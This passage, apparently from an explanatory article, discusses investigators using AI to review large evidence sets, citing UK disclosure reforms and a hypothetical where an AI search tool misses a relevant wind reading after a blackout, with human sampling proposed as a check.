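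Investigators elsewhere are already turning to AI because their files have grown too large. The average British fraud case now contains more than 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, and the government plans to let police use AI to review and summarise evidence. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* argues that human judgement remains embedded in such a system, in choices about training data, ranking and instructions that its users may not control or understand.

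The same thing could happen after a blackout. An investigator might ask an AI tool for every record relevant to line C, and the tool might leave out the missing wind reading because the weather station's entry is only a number and doesn't mention the line. The investigator would then be relying on a machine to choose which evidence of machine decisions to review. Saving the search instructions and having a person read a random sample of the records the tool left out would at least give the operator's lawyer a chance to find the entry.
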